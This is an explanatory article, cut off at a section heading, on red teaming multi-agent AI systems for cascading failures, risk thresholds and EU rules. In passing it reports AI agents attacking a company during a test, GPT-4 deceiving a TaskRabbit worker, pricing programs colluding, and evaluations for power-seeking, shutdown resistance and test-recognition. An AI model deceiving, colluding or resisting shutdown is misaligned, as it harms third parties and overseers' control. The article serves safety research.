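# Red teaming AI systems for cascading and systemic failures: methods and published examples

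## Cascading and systemic failures, and what red teaming for them means

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before an attack or accident exposes them. In artificial intelligence, the term usually describes trying to make one model misbehave, for example by prompting a chatbot until it gives instructions it should refuse. Red teaming for systemic failure starts with a small fault, a hostile message or a poor decision, and tests whether its effects spread through the software, services and organisations connected to the model. This has become a practical concern because companies now deploy models as agents, which carry out many steps using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system, and because these agents increasingly exchange messages with one another.

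### Where the practice came from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the practice to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an outsider would. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up units to argue against their colleagues' conclusions.

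Red teaming traditionally includes both attacking a system and questioning the assumptions behind it. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI developers adopted the attacks but largely dropped the questioning. Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Majumdar and colleagues separate "micro-level" red teaming, which probes a model, from "macro-level" red teaming, which covers the whole life of a system from the first proposal to its retirement. They complain that hardly anyone does macro-level red teaming. Before anyone writes code, a macro-level team might ask how two components could interact in ways their designers did not intend.

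*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from computer security. It argues that real attackers target the weakest point, which in a complex AI system is more likely to lie in the dependencies between pieces of software than in the model alone. Both papers argue for a position. Anderson (2026) comes closer to a count in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, having looked for tests of groups of agents in system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. He found some basic ones in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and otherwise only Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses. Shevlane and colleagues, who proposed testing individual models for dangerous capabilities in 2023, had already warned that such tests can miss harms that depend on the world around the model.

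### How it differs from benchmarks, audits and fault injection

A benchmark for an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might consist of five hundred stored customer requests, scored by the share the agent handles correctly. Anyone can run the same requests on a later model and compare the scores. An auditor would report whether the shop complies with a written standard, such as a rule that a person must approve every refund above a certain sum. An engineer doing fault injection would put a chosen fault into the running system, such as a payment service that answers thirty seconds late, and measure the effects.

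A red teamer sets out to get the shop's money. She tries one story, sees why the agent refused it, and tries a better one. She may also slow the payment service down, as the engineer did, and discover that the agent stops waiting and pays a second time. If her brief covers the whole system, she then finds out what the bookkeeping agent does with two payments against one order. Her work is distinctive because she chooses each move based on the result of the last one, without a list of faults to look for. This makes her results hard to compare with anybody else's. They show that a failure can happen, but are little help in estimating how often it will.

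Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a technical measurement of what a model can do, often against a benchmark, while risk managers use it to mean the later decision on whether a risk is acceptable. A company can therefore finish its technical evaluations without having decided whether the risks are acceptable.

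### Cascades, common causes and interactions

In a cascading failure, one fault causes others in turn, so the total harm exceeds that of the original fault. For example, a train breaks down at a junction in the morning rush. The trains behind it wait, their crews arrive too late for their next shifts, and by evening the operator is cancelling services on lines nowhere near the junction.

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share something. For example, if a traveller sets two alarm clocks that are both plugged into the wall, a power cut will silence both. The second clock is a backup if the first one breaks, but not if the power fails.

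An interaction failure comes from the way parts combine. Each fault may be trivial, or every part may be working as its designer intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow opened his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* with an example, retold in Psych Safety's summary of the same name. A person misses a job interview after the coffee pot cracks, the car keys end up behind a locked door, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike removes the last way of getting there. Each mishap is a nuisance with an obvious backup. Perrow attributes the missed interview to the structure of the whole arrangement rather than to any individual mishap.

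Real failures can combine these mechanisms. The failure of a shared supplier can take down two services at once, and each outage can then start its own cascade. "Systemic failure" is the general term for the failure of a whole system or service through any of these mechanisms.

### Perrow on complexity and coupling

Perrow began studying accidents in 1979, when he was asked for a position paper on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He came to think that two properties of the plant mattered more than any single mistake. The first was interactive complexity, meaning that parts could affect one another in ways the designers had not planned and the operators could not see. The second was tight coupling, meaning that a change in one part quickly forced changes in others, leaving no time to stop and think.

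A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, and vice versa. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note about Perrow's book on a US government patient-safety site, suggests that many health-care organisations are complex in his sense but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. Staff can usually take a few days to sort out a muddled referral, but they can't delay care for a patient on the operating table.

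Ohio University's *Book Review*, written for a course, describes the accident step by step. Two pumps in the secondary cooling circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked past some seals and produced a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that had been closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have revealed this. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The control panel light for that valve showed only that the signal to close had been sent. All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds. Nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and about a third of the coolant escaped.

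Many parts of the plant would have passed a test. An operator checked the emergency pumps and found them running. The light on the panel worked as designed. When the operators later cut back the flow of emergency water, they were following a standard procedure meant to protect another safety device.

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, defines a normal accident as one in which everybody tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and tight coupling turns the interaction into a cascade. He does not count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents because the people in charge did not try hard to be safe. Fukushima's operator, for example, later admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Complexity and coupling made those disasters worse but did not cause them. The same caution seems right when classifying AI failures, because calling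 a failure "emergent" can hide the fact that somebody missed a warning.

Researchers have long disagreed about how widely the theory applies. Scholars of "high reliability organisations" point to air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled yet have avoided catastrophe for long periods. Perrow's two properties help identify systems that can fail in this way, but a tester who wants a failure rate has to measure it.

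Perrow's remedy was to divide systems into modules with few connections between them, so that a failure in one module tends to stay there. He adds that engineers can then test each module independently instead of testing the whole system. Component testing is therefore enough only to the extent that the components are separate.

An opinion column in Mint (2026), by the chief economic adviser to the Government of India, places networks of AI agents among the systems Perrow considered dangerous. A corrupted memory file affects every later session of an agent that reads it, and a compromised agent can pass the corruption on at machine speed. The columnist concludes that nobody can know the possible failures in advance, so those who want to deploy agents widely should bear the burden of proof. The columnist is right that agents with shared memory and no pauses are tightly coupled, but tight coupling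 is partly a design choice. A developer can give each agent its own memory or delay payments by an hour, and a red team can test how much these changes would help.

### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

Perrow wrote about plants with human operators. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, examines what can go wrong when interacting AI agents make many of the decisions. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether we want them to cooperate.

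Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. When these two models drove together, the ambulance failed to get a clear path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for unspecialised models. The experiment is small and the models are old, but the failure has little to do with weak ability, since either convention works well among drivers who share it.

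Conflict covers cases in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the fifteen models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. When one agent began to take too much, others often took more in response, so here the conflict produced a cascade.

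Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically at the expense of a third party. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% where two stations shared a local market, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Other explanations are harder to exclude in real markets than in a laboratory, but the evidence suggests that pricing programs can learn to keep prices up without instructions to do so.

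This classification sorts failures by the agents' goals, whereas cascades, common causes and interactions are ways for a fault to spread, so one failure can be classified both ways. Many of the failures that concern red teamers, such as a hostile message that one agent forwards to the next, have little to do with those goals. Hammond and colleagues cover these under seven "risk factors", including unequal information, feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another, weak security, and the effects of the network connecting the agents. Network effects, which matter most here, include errors that grow as agents pass them along and correlated failures among agents built on the same model. In both cases, a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. A footnote in the report describes a harmless case from 2011, in which two simple pricing programs on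 Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

These problems can arise even when one company controls all the agents, not only in open markets. Reid and colleagues studied that setting for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and concluded that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Anderson made the same claim more generally, a month after it emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, arguing that a group can lack a safety property that all its members have, and can have a dangerous ability that none of them has alone.

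### Three calculations

This can sound mysterious, but in simple cases it is a matter of multiplication.

Start with steps in a row. Reid and colleagues describe a company in which one agent processes a new employee, another opens the computer accounts and a third sets up the pay. Suppose the whole job takes ten steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time, and that one failed step spoils the job. The chance that everything goes right is

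0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so nearly one new employee in five starts with something wrong. To get the whole job up to 98%, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that no later step repairs an earlier one. A good check halfway along would improve the result, and an early mistake that confuses later steps would make it worse.

Hammond and colleagues measured a decline of this sort. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round they tested whether the model could answer ten factual questions about the original article from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A steady loss of roughly 6% per rewrite would produce that drop. A current model would presumably lose less each time, but the losses would still compound.

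The usual defence against such errors is to add reviewers. Say that three of them, human or machine, each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error with probability

0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, for instance a blind spot in the model that all three run on. These shared misses happen together, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The rest, 8% for each reviewer, remain independent. The chance that an error gets past everyone is then about

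0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2%,

which is twenty times as high. A fourth reviewer of the same kind hardly helps: with independent reviewers the figure would drop to 0.01%, and here it stays at 2%.

The one-fifth share is an assumption, and the true share will differ from system to system, but there are reasons to doubt that it is close to zero. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar underlying models to power many of the world's agents. Reid and colleagues add "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. Even reviewers built on different models may therefore stop being independent once they can read each other's verdicts. Anderson advises always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally one from another family. A tester can estimate the shared part by giving all the reviewers the same errors and counting how often they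 all miss the same one. Testing the reviewers one at a time would show a 10% miss rate whether or not their misses were shared.

The last calculation concerns spread from agent to agent, and borrows a tool from the study of epidemics. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes a fault. If an agent messages 5 others, and each accepts a bad instruction with probability 0.15, then

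R = 5 × 0.15 = 0.75.

The first agent affects 0.75 others on average, those affect 0.75² ≈ 0.56 more, and so on. The average cascade, counting the agent that started it, reaches

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 agents.

An acceptance rate of 0.19 would look much the same in most tests of a single agent, but it raises R to 0.95, and the average cascade then reaches 20 agents. At 0.25, R is 1.25 and the sum no longer converges, so the spread can continue until it runs out of fresh agents. R can also exceed 1 without any change to the agent itself. If the acceptance rate stays at 0.15 but each agent is connected to seven others instead of five, R rises to 1.05.

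This model covers only what Anderson calls agent-agent spread. He distinguishes it from environment-agent spread, in which many agents read the same poisoned web page or work in the same code repository. In that case the agents don't have to pass anything to each other, so the calculation for the three reviewers fits better.

Testing these systems one part at a time would have correctly produced the figures 98%, 10% and 15%. But the number of steps, the overlap between the reviewers' misses and the number of contacts decided the outcomes, and a test of a single agent cannot measure these because they depend on how the parts are arranged. The figures for the parts are still needed to calculate the outcomes, but they are sufficient only where something like Perrow's modules confines a failure to the part where it began.

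The obvious alternative is to run the whole system, but chance affects the result. With R at 1.25, and each of the five contacts accepting or refusing independently, about 55% of cascades still die out by chance. A red team that released one bad instruction and saw it die out would therefore learn very little. Even with five runs, all five would die out about one time in twenty.

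## What the risk frameworks of 2023 and 2024 ask for

Before a developer tests a system, somebody has to decide which failures to look for and how bad a result must be to change a decision. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes what to test for in the most capable AI models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how much risk a company or regulator should accept. Neither paper is a protocol for testing cascades, but similar ideas now appear in company policies and in the European Union's code for AI developers, so it helps to know where a cascade would fit.

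### Dangerous capabilities and alignment

Shevlane and 20 co-authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, were concerned with very large-scale harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a war between states. They divided testing into dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model is able to cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to.

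"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, without claiming that the list is complete. Five are useful for attacking or influencing people: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and acquiring weapons. The other four are long-horizon planning; AI development, which means building or adapting other AI systems; situational awareness, which includes a model knowing whether it is being tested; and self-proliferation, which means a model breaking out of its environment, earning money and running further AI systems. According to the paper, the worst scenarios will probably combine several capabilities, and a model that lacks one on its own can sometimes obtain it from its user, a hired worker or another AI system.

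"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) offers a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its goals are wrong. A developer who wants to release such a model needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence from alignment evaluations that the model will behave as intended.

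Those evaluations should check whether the model pursues long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it, seeks power, or resists shutdown. They should also check whether someone can induce it to collude with other AI systems against human interests, and whether it withstands malicious users' attempts to access its dangerous capabilities.

Collusion is the only one of these that necessarily involves a second AI system. A tester could pair the model with another agent that proposes a secret arrangement, and count how often the model accepts. This two-agent test would not show whether the arrangement spreads to a third agent, or how it affects the business they all work for.

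Shevlane and colleagues expect alignment to be harder to test than capability. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if given a convincing opportunity to prevent a shutdown. They therefore want tests in as many settings as possible, including honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving.

### From test results to decisions

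The evaluations would come from three sources. A developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access. Outside researchers, probably using a programming interface, can explore the model or look for something specific. Independent auditors judge whether a model is safe to release or a new one is safe to train. The 2023 paper described the supply of such auditors as underdeveloped.

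A developer should delay or pause a training run if weaker models, or checks during training, give worrying results. It can then study the cause, change its methods or train a smaller model. When it deploys a model, it should widen access gradually as evidence of safety accumulates, keep monitoring, and be ready to end the deployment at any time. It should also report worrying results to other developers and regulators, and share its risk assessments before release.

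The paper's advice on security comes closest to a test for cascades. Shevlane and colleagues recommend "intensive security red-teaming for the entire infrastructure" used to build and run a model, along with isolation and a means of quickly disabling the model's actions and connections. Such a red team might well discover that one stolen password gives access to five services. But its job is to stop intruders, disloyal staff or the model itself, so it would have little reason to look for failures that arise when two agents, neither of them malicious, misinterpret each other's output. They also recommend testing models both alone and inside wider systems, with tools, filters and other models attached, but they give no method for testing the wider systems.

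### What the 2023 paper leaves out

Shevlane and colleagues exclude structural risks, which depend especially on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces. They reason that testing a model reveals less about risks that come mainly from outside it. They also exclude risks from models that perform important tasks incompetently, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness are most relevant to those.

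Both exclusions make sense in a paper about misuse and misalignment, but together they leave out many ordinary cascades. In the earlier shop example, the refund agent pays a customer twice because the payment service is slow. The bookkeeping agent might then detect two payments against one order and freeze the account, and a supplier's agent might stop deliveries because its invoice wasn't paid. This cascade involves no misuse or bad intentions. The first mistake was incompetence, and its spread depended on arrangements outside the model, which is at least close to what the paper calls structural risk. An accuracy test could find the double payment, but not the failures that followed.

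The paper also acknowledges that nobody can fully anticipate before deployment how a model will interact with a complex environment, for example when it operates among other agents in changing conditions. It proposes monitoring the early stages of deployment and designing new tests based on what is found.

Widening access step by step should work for faults that develop slowly, but it works less well where agents are tightly coupled, because the first sign of a problem may be the accident itself. A small deployment can also be misleading, since each agent has fewer others to contact and the reproduction number is therefore lower. A developer could see nothing wrong at each step and still push that number above 1.

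"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists six limitations of evaluations. The first is factors beyond the AI system, such as other models released later that the model uses as tools. The second is routes to harm that nobody has thought of, and the third is properties that are hard to detect. For example, researchers found only months after the release of GPT-3 that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly more capable, and a model might behave well because it recognises a test. The fourth is emergence, meaning abilities that appear only in larger models, so that tests of small models fail to predict them. Groups of agents pose a similar problem, since a failure may appear only when there are enough of them. The last two are the shortage of outside evaluators and the danger that people trust the results too much.

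Testing can cause harm as well. During an evaluation of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also began in a test, and was roughly the kind of accident they had in mind. Shevlane and colleagues conclude that model evaluation is necessary but not sufficient.

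### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

If a tester reports that an agent accepts 15% of bad instructions, someone has to decide whether that is too many. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three kinds of threshold for making such decisions.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵, and a US executive order in force when Koessler and colleagues wrote used 10²⁶. Developers can easily measure training compute and forecast it early in development, but it is a very poor guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

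A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, beyond which a developer requires extra safety measures. It is closer to the harm, and evaluators can test for it. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies based on such thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues consider the name wrong because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do.

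A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that an AI system raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. Such a threshold is in theory the best basis for a decision, but according to Koessler and colleagues, estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for anyone to depend on one.

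Other industries do use such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, an aircraft flying day and night would have one such failure about every 114,000 years on average. For the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

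These numbers do not transfer easily. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The unit also matters. If a regulator allowed one serious failure per billion agent-hours, matching the aviation figure, a million agents running continuously would produce one about every six weeks. A limit for a network of agents would therefore have to apply to the whole network over a fixed period.

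A company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk, comparing it with the limit, and adding safety measures until the estimate is low enough. Most industries work this way. A company can also use the threshold indirectly, by starting from the acceptable risk, tracing how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and setting a capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they decide which safety measures to require.

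Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the indirect use, with the direct use as a supplement. In both cases, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They add that companies setting capability thresholds had mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and had paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

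Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because they are defined by the harm itself. A company can apply one standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget accordingly. The company also has to decide what is acceptable before it sees the result, which makes a bad result harder to rationalise. A regulator can set the limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, so today's safety measures don't become fixed in law.

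All of this depends on the estimate, and Koessler and colleagues regard how hard it is to make one as the strongest objection to their proposal. There are few past incidents to learn from. The worst events are rare, and some will be of kinds nobody has imagined. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and expressing a guess as a number can make it look rigorous.

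Cascades make the problem worse because, when the reproduction number is close to 1, a small error in an agent's measured acceptance rate causes a large error in the expected cascade size.

Two further objections concern judgement rather than measurement. The first is that general-purpose AI has so many uses that no developer can foresee them all or answer for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem with causation, and that a regulator can specify which effects count. The second is that people will disagree about how much risk to accept and how to value lives. Koessler and colleagues respond that companies already make this choice, without stating it, every time they release a model.

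How much of a cascade a threshold covers depends on which effects it counts. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, counting only first-order effects, meaning harm that comes directly from developing, deploying or using the AI. This would include harm to users and harm by malicious actors, but not the hardship of workers whom AI displaces. They admit that the line can be blurry. Under this rule, the shop's double payment would count but the supplier's missed deliveries might not, so the threshold could leave out most of the damage from a cascade.

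Koessler and colleagues mention cascading failures only once, in passing. They advise companies to consider principles of safe design, including loose coupling of components, when setting capability thresholds, and they cite Perrow among others.

### A risk model for a cascade

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk models to map the pathways from an ability to a harm. Engineers often draw risk models as fault trees or event trees. An assessor can estimate each step separately, as some do for the stages of a biological attack.

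Neither paper builds a risk model for a cascade, but a simple one is easy to write down. Imagine a company whose agents read incoming email, and suppose that a hostile message can spread from the agent that reads it to the agents that make payments. The expected number of harmful cascades per year is then

n × a × s × u,

where each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. The values below are invented for illustration.

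| Term | Value | What a red team could supply |
|---|---|---|
| n: hostile messages per year | 200 | Nothing. This depends on attackers, so the company needs mail records and intelligence. |
| a: chance that the first agent acts on a message | 0.02 | An estimate for the kinds of message the team tried |
| s: chance that the fault then reaches the payment agents | 0.10 | An estimate, provided that the test system has the same connections as the real one |
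| u: chance that nobody stops it in time | 0.25 | A rough estimate, since staff may be more alert during an exercise |
| Harm per cascade | not set | The agents and accounts affected inside the company, but not the losses of its customers and suppliers |

Multiplying the four values gives 0.1, or one harmful cascade every ten years. If the company will accept only one every hundred years, its risk is ten times too high.

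The company can also work backwards from a risk threshold, which is the indirect way to use one. With the other values fixed, a would have to fall from 2% to 0.2%, which is a requirement on the model. Alternatively, the company could separate the payment agents from the rest until s fell from 10% to 1%, which is a requirement on the layout of the system. Capability thresholds, the form that Koessler and colleagues discuss, set requirements only on the model. For cascades, a limit on coupling may be easier to meet, and a red team could test it.

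The least certain number in the table is n. If its true value lay anywhere between 20 and 2,000, the result would range from one cascade in a hundred years to one a year, and red teaming would not narrow that range. The value of a will usually be too high for the average hostile email, because red teamers search for messages that work, so their success rate describes a determined attacker.

Cascades that start with an ordinary mistake are easier to estimate because n would be the number of occasions for the mistake, such as refunds per year, which the company can count in its own records. Shevlane and colleagues left these failures of competence out of scope, but a red team may be able to estimate them more reliably than some of the cases in scope.

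A red team can also find a pathway that the risk model omits. The model in effect assigns such a pathway zero probability, and Koessler and colleagues concede that a complete model is extremely difficult to build. Discovering that instructions can travel between agents through a shared calendar may be more useful than a better estimate of *a*.

### What companies have taken up

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. The policies already published relied on capabilities.

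Such policies have since begun to refer to cascades. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a model framework that companies can adapt. In the August version, METR (2025) singles out four key systemic risks, including cyber offence, partly for their potential to have cascading effects. A later version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), takes the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the EU's code, with additions from existing company policies and a Californian law. Citing possible cascades to help explain why a risk is serious, as the August version does, is different from testing whether a fault in one agent would spread to others. Anderson's 2026 search of developers' system cards found very few tests of groups of agents.

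### "Systemic risk" in EU law

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain (the businesses that build on a model and their customers). The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

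Systemic risk in the legal sense differs from systemic failure in the engineering sense. A model that helps one person make a biological weapon can pose a systemic risk even if every computer involved works perfectly. A dozen cheap agents might bring down a hospital's booking service through a chain of small errors. If much weaker models would have failed in the same way, this probably falls outside the legal definition, because the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

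Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its chapter on safety and security. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, co-wrote both papers. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The chairs assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

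Cascades do appear in the Code's appendices. When signatories identify systemic risks, they have to consider whether a risk could set off chain reactions or other systemic risks. This is a "contributing" characteristic, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to be systemic. The possible sources of risk include collusion, as in the 2023 paper, and several that Shevlane and colleagues left aside or mentioned only briefly: unreliable performance, poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems, and interactions between systems more generally.

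A signatory could therefore identify a cascade among agents as a systemic risk, and would then have to write scenarios for it, test for it and estimate it. But only four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Any other risk counts only if the provider's own process identifies it and it meets the legal definition. The chapter applies to models, not to the systems built around them, although Samwald and colleagues add that assessments should consider system architecture and other software as far as a provider can reasonably foresee them.

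### The Code's testing duties

At a minimum, signatories must carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market. Samwald and colleagues list red teaming, benchmarks and simulations among the acceptable methods. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.

An appendix, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the detailed requirements. Evaluators must test a model with tools and supporting software similar to those it will have when deployed, and must check whether its safeguards withstand attack. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already passed, or the provider searched early for such evaluators and found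 none.

These rules would improve a test for cascades, but they do not require one. A developer could give an agent realistic tools and test it thoroughly without connecting it to a second agent. Results must also be reproducible, which is difficult in red teaming because each move depends on the last. A team can partly meet this requirement by recording every step so that others can replay a successful attack.

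The Code adopts much of what Koessler and colleagues proposed, but it sets no numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion. Signatories have to model each risk and estimate its probability and severity, though they can use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number. For the four compulsory risks, they must set tiers based on capabilities and may add estimates of risk. They can proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories choose the acceptable level but have to define it in advance. Defining it in advance should make motivated reasoning harder, as Koessler and colleagues hoped. Koessler and colleagues also considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but the Code leaves that decision to signatories.

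Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the law behind the Code by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

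Responsibility for a cascade that crosses several companies is harder to assign. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how a provider should divide four roles among its own people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. In the shop example, the model's provider, the shop, the payment service and the supplier could each manage their own part well, yet nobody would be responsible for testing the connections between them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Australian government, provides a framework specifically for agents that work across organisations.

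## How a system-level red-team exercise is designed

In a system-level red-team exercise, a team introduces a fault into a set of connected agents and follows its effects until they die out or somebody stops them. The team has to map the system, choose the faults and where to introduce them, decide what to compare the results with, and set limits on the test. In their July 2025 guide for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues described emerging principles for assessing groups of agents but no mature standards. A team therefore has to assemble its method from recent AI guides and older engineering practice.

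### What counts as a cascade

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, gave cascading failures their own entry, ASI08, in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its announcement describes them as false signals that cascade through automated pipelines with escalating impact. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports a fuller description from OWASP, in which an initial defect is amplified into system-wide impact, with symptoms such as rapid propagation, feedback, and spread from one customer's systems to another's. Corrupted memory and forged messages between agents have separate entries, so one incident can fall under two entries, for its cause and its spread. OWASP says more than 100 industry experts helped develop the list. The announcement includes real cases for some entries, such as an attack on Gemini's memory, but none for cascading failures.

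A second OWASP document, version 0.8 of a scoring system for agent risks, defines a cascade more narrowly, as one that starts with a security compromise in one agent. Its list of key risks is broader and includes agents that each follow safe instructions but jointly cause damage, and false statements that one agent makes up by accident and others take as fact. The list is a better guide for a red team than the definition, because a team that looked only for intruders would miss both of these risks. In one of the document's example scenarios, a customer-service agent passes on corrupted data, and the agents that handle loans and fraud checks cannot validate it. They treat the errors as temporary and keep retrying until the retries overwhelm the core systems and fraudulent transactions get through.

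### Testing beyond the model

Majumdar and colleagues, who criticize AI red teaming for concentrating on single models, divide macro-level red teaming of a system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The design and deployment stages matter most for cascades. During design, the team asks how data could change as it moves between components. During deployment, it asks whether a surge in real use could start a cascade, whether part of the service keeps running when an update fails, and whether the circuit breakers work. These are software that automatically cuts off a failing service so that other services stop waiting for it.

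They then add a "meta-level", which coordinates the testing of models and systems. It consists of six recommendations: look for behaviour that arises only from interactions, combine red teaming with ordinary testing, set up shared channels for reporting flaws, pass findings in both directions between the two levels, include emergent behaviour in threat models, and keep watching for changes after release. Passing findings in both directions is probably the easiest to adopt. For example, if a model tester discovers that a model misreads numbers written with a decimal comma, the system team can start its tests from that fault.

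Anderson's search of system cards supports the criticism of current practice. The proposed remedy has less evidence behind it, since Majumdar and colleagues report no exercise in which their framework found failures that model testing had missed. They also concede that methods from computer security may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, and that someone still has to build tools for tracing interactions between components.

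### Six failure modes to look for

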